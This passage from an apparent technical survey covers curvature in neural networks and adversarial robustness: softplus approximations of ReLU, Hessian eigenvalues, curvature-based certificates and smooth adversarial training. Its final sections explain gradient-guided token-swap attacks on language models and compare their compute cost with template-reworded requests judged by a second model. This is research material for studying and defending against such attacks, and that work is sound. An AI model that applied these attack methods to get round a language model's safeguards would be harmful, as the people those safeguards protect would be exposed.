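| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.044 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 0.0044 | 250 | $4\times10^{-41}$ |

As $\alpha$ grows, the curvature at any fixed distance from the kink goes to zero, while the total change in slope stays the same. The limit is the ReLU, which has no curvature on either side of the kink and a jump in slope at it. If an attacker's steps are much longer than the width of the band where the slope changes, a step across the band changes the gradient by as much as a step across a kink would.

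Suppose both hidden units in the two-input example use softplus with $\alpha=10$, and the first class is correct. At (1, 0.5), far from either kink, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 1.87 and −0.04, close to the ReLU network's 1.97 and 0. At (0.75, 0.75), where the ReLU network has a kink, they are 0.48 and −4.21. If the second class is correct instead, the eigenvalues at that point are 5.89 and 0.52, so with softplus the Hessian depends on which class is correct.

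Negative eigenvalues allow the loss to peak in the interior of the budget, where an attack with shrinking steps can settle. The convergence theorems for PGD and Frank-Wolfe also apply, because the gradient's rate of change is bounded. But in this example the bound grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and so does the number of steps the theorems require.

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) approximated the ReLU with a softplus of sharpness 1,000 in order to measure curvature. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian averaged about 6,060 on test images. Divided by the length of the gradient, it averaged 271. At that rate, moving the input a Euclidean distance of 0.004 could change the gradient by its own length.

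They then trained networks with a penalty on sharpness and limits on how much each layer can amplify its input. This reduced the ratio from 271 to 70, but accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 rose only from 37.6% to 39.7%. A penalty on the length of the gradient raised it to 61.1%, and both penalties together to 63.4%, compared with 64.7% for adversarial training. An epoch took 350 seconds with both penalties and about 500 with adversarial training.

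Some attacks need a smooth network because they differentiate the gradient. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) alters an image so that the network's saliency map changes but its prediction does not. This requires second derivatives, which are zero inside each linear region of a ReLU network. The paper therefore computes the change on a copy of the network with sharp softplus units, then tests the altered image on the original network.

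### Gates, attention and layer normalisation

GELU multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Its second derivative is 0.80 at zero and turns negative beyond $\pm\sqrt2$, so a single unit is convex for some inputs and concave for others. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies $t$ by the sigmoid of $t$, and its second derivative peaks at 0.5.

SwiGLU, common in language models, multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of the input by another linear function. For a gated unit $\phi(a^{\top}x)\,(b^{\top}x)$, the Hessian is

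$$\phi''(a^{\top}x)\,(b^{\top}x)\,aa^{\top}+\phi'(a^{\top}x)\,(ab^{\top}+ba^{\top}).$$

If $\phi$ is the ReLU, the first term vanishes but the second does not, so a network with ReLU gates is quadratic or of higher degree between its kinks. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the second term has eigenvalues 1 and −1 wherever the gate is open, so the unit curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another.

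*GmNet* (2025) reports that an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 had 46.7% accuracy under PGD with GELU gates and 45.7% with ReLU gates. A one-point difference in a single comparison is too small to attribute to smoothness.

Attention replaces each position's vector with a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score is the product of two linear functions of the layer's input. The layer would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they change with the input. If there are two positions, the weight on one is the sigmoid of the difference in scores. The sigmoid curves upwards when the weight is below one half and downwards when it is above.

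Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation at inference, it computes both from the current input. The result is a constant times the unit vector in the direction of the centred vector. When a centred vector of length $r$ starts to move perpendicular to itself, the component of its unit vector along the original direction has a second derivative of $-1/r^2$, so the curvature is strongest for short vectors. A transformer is therefore not piecewise linear even if all its activation functions are ReLUs.

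### Certificates from a curvature bound

If an evaluator knows how sharply a network can curve, a limited calculation can rule out every adversarial example within some distance. Let $f=z_y-z_t$ be the lead of the correct class over class $t$, and suppose no eigenvalue of its Hessian is below $-\mu$ anywhere. Singla and Feizi look for the nearest point $x$ to the image $x_0$ at which $f$ is zero. They replace this constraint with a penalty and minimise

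$$\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\eta f(x).$$

The first term contributes 1 to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the second contributes at least $-\eta\mu$. The expression is therefore convex for any $\eta$ between 0 and $1/\mu$, and gradient descent can find its minimum. The minimum is at most half the squared distance to the true boundary, since the penalty is zero on the boundary. The evaluator chooses the $\eta$ that gives the largest minimum and converts that minimum into a distance within which no adversarial example for class $t$ exists.

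This distance is exact if $f$ is zero at the minimising point, because that point then lies on the decision boundary and no other boundary point is closer. This happens if $\mu$ times the boundary point's distance is no more than the length of the gradient there, so that the curvature bound keeps the gradient from changing too much over the length of the attack.

In the softplus version of the two-input example, the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian lie between 0 and 10. With the crude bound $\mu=10$, the method certifies a distance of 0.332 from (1, 0.5), but the margin at the minimising point is 0.18, so the check fails. With the correct lower bound of zero, the method finds the closest boundary point, at a distance of 0.342.

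Singla and Feizi calculate separate upper and lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they use a single bound built from products of the weight matrices' norms, which quickly becomes loose. They tested the method on MNIST with sigmoid networks, with and without a penalty on the bound during training:

| Hidden layers | Closest point found, no penalty | Closest point found, with penalty | Clean accuracy, no penalty | Clean accuracy, with penalty |
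|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.77% | 98.30% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.52% | 97.60% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.22% | 95.24% |

A related calculation finds the worst perturbation within a given $\ell_2$ radius. At a radius of 0.5, it succeeded for every image on the penalised networks but for at most 5% on the others, so the method depends on training that keeps the curvature low.

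When Singla and Feizi also trained on these worst perturbations, they certified 69.8% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58 for a softplus network with one hidden layer. Methods based on interval bounds reached at most 45.0%. With three hidden layers, the figures were 53.2% and 44.7%. The networks are small, and the certificates were computed for samples of 150 images. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes curvature bounds layer by layer so that they scale better, but leaves tighter bounds for deeper networks to future work.

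Smoothness alone does not make the problem easy, although Singla and Feizi contrast their results with its NP-hardness for ReLU networks. The network that encodes a logic formula has a margin of −0.5 somewhere if the formula has a solution, and at least 0.5 everywhere if it does not. Replacing its $N$ ReLUs with softplus changes the margin by at most $N\log2/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ above about $1.4N$, the sign of the margin still shows whether the formula has a solution, so the search is just as hard. The certificates are easy to compute because the curvature is low, and the curvature bound grows with $\alpha$.

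### Smooth adversarial training

Smoothness may also help adversarial training, which uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights. Xie and colleagues separated these two effects in 2020 by training a 50-layer network on ImageNet with a one-step attack at a budget of 4/255. With ReLU throughout, its accuracy under 200 steps of PGD was 33.0%. Keeping ReLU in the forward pass but using softplus in the backward pass raised this to 34.5% when done only for the attack, 35.8% when done only for the weight updates, and 36.9% when done for both.

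Using softplus in the forward pass as well gave 38.7%, and SiLU gave 42.3%, with slightly higher clean accuracy than ReLU. A smooth function that, like ReLU, is zero for all negative inputs reached 40.3%, so the improvement does not depend on how units respond to negative inputs. A second attack step during training improved the ReLU network by only 0.6 points.

Later tests on ImageNet found a smaller gain. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues also trained 50-layer networks with a fast one-step method, and SiLU added 3.5 points under ten-step PGD. Results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Xie and colleagues found that softplus added 2.3 points there but SiLU did worse than ReLU. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports gains of about one point for SiLU and no clear pattern for other smooth functions. *Bag of Tricks for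 Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a gain of 1.4 points for softplus.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that common smooth functions are not sharp enough. They trained 18-layer networks with many values of $\alpha$ and got the best results when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10. For softplus, this means an $\alpha$ between 16 and 40. The table compares robust accuracies in per cent, at a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

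| Source | Dataset | ReLU | SiLU | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | 33.0 | 42.3 | 38.7 |
| Peng and colleagues | ImageNet | 30.59 | 34.07 | |
| *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* | CIFAR-10 | 51.06 | 49.41 | |
| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* | CIFAR-10 | 48.96 | | 50.35 |
| Yu, Su and Zhu | CIFAR-10 | 51.37 | 48.08 | 54.57 |

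Yu, Su and Zhu's gain of 3.2 points for tuned softplus is promising, but each of their figures comes from a single training run. They also tuned the sharpness of their own functions but left the others at their standard settings. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven activation functions and concluded that ReLU was usually best. But the comparison relied mainly on FGSM, which can greatly overestimate robustness.

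Low curvature has a clearer effect on overfitting. The CIFAR-10 figures from *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* are for the best point during training. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 33 points higher on training images than on test images with ReLU, and 7 points higher with SiLU. On CIFAR-100, the final robust accuracy was 18.8% with ReLU and 24.3% with SiLU, although their best values were almost equal. A leaky ReLU with similar slopes on both sides also prevented overfitting, so the bend has to be gentle but doesn't have to be smooth.

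### Why a gradient only guesses at a token swap

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The model is differentiable with respect to these vectors, but only the embeddings of tokens in its vocabulary correspond to text, so an attacker can replace one token with another but cannot move its embedding a tenth of the way towards the other's.

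If $g_i$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the first-order estimate of the effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is

$$g_i^{\top}(e_b-e_a),$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. One backward pass provides the gradients for all positions, so an attacker can estimate every possible swap at once. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is two million estimates.

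The estimates are unreliable because a swap moves the embedding a long way. If the old and new embeddings have equal length and are perpendicular, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. By comparison, changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by about 6% of its length, if the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. Even over that smaller distance, the gradient of an image classifier can change a lot.

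Such an estimate can fail in attention. Suppose a swap raises the difference between two attention scores from −4 to 4. The weight on the first position rises from 0.02 to 0.98, but the slope at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.14. If the loss falls in proportion to this weight, ranking swaps by the gradient can put this one below a swap that lowers the loss only a third as much. For a swap that starts where the curve is steep, the gradient can greatly overestimate the improvement.

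Estimates for several swaps also cannot be reliably added together, because the effect of one word depends on the others. In the second-order expansion, these interactions appear in the parts of the Hessian that link different positions, and the gradient omits them. Trying all combinations is impossible, since 20 positions and 100,000 tokens allow $10^{100}$ of them. A search can therefore use the gradient to narrow the options, but it has to run the model on many candidates to find which ones lower the loss.

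### What the forward passes cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare attacks on language models by the number of arithmetic operations they use, because counting queries treats cheap and expensive attacks alike. They estimate that a forward pass takes $2NL$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, and that a backward pass takes twice as many. The gradient-based attack in their study computes one gradient per step and checks 128 candidates. They count the gradient as three forward passes to allow for the additional work of ranking tokens, so the search takes

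$$(128+3)\cdot2NL$$

operations per step. The candidates account for 98% of this. For large models, counting the gradient as two or four forward passes instead changes the total by only about 1%.

By the same accounting, a step of PGD on an image takes as much computation as three forward passes, while a step of the token search takes as much as 131, or about 44 times as many. The language models are also much larger than the image classifiers. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, one search step takes about 183 trillion operations. A 50-layer ImageNet classifier needs about 8 billion operations for a forward pass, so a PGD step takes about 24 billion. A full AutoAttack run on that classifier, at about 9,800 passes per image, would take roughly 90 trillion operations, about half as many as one step of the token search.

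Checking whether an attack succeeded also takes more computation for a language model than for an image classifier, where one forward pass is enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues generate a response from the language model and have a second model with 8 billion parameters judge it. With typical lengths of 250 tokens for the response and 2,000 for the judge's input, this adds about 36 trillion operations per step.

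An attack that rewords a request from a template, without gradients or a candidate search, has to compute only the response and the judgement. Each step therefore takes about a sixth of the computation of a gradient-guided step, so a gradient-guided step is worthwhile only if it achieves as much as about six reworded requests. For the attacks on Inception V3, by contrast, gradients reduced the number of passes more than a thousandfold.
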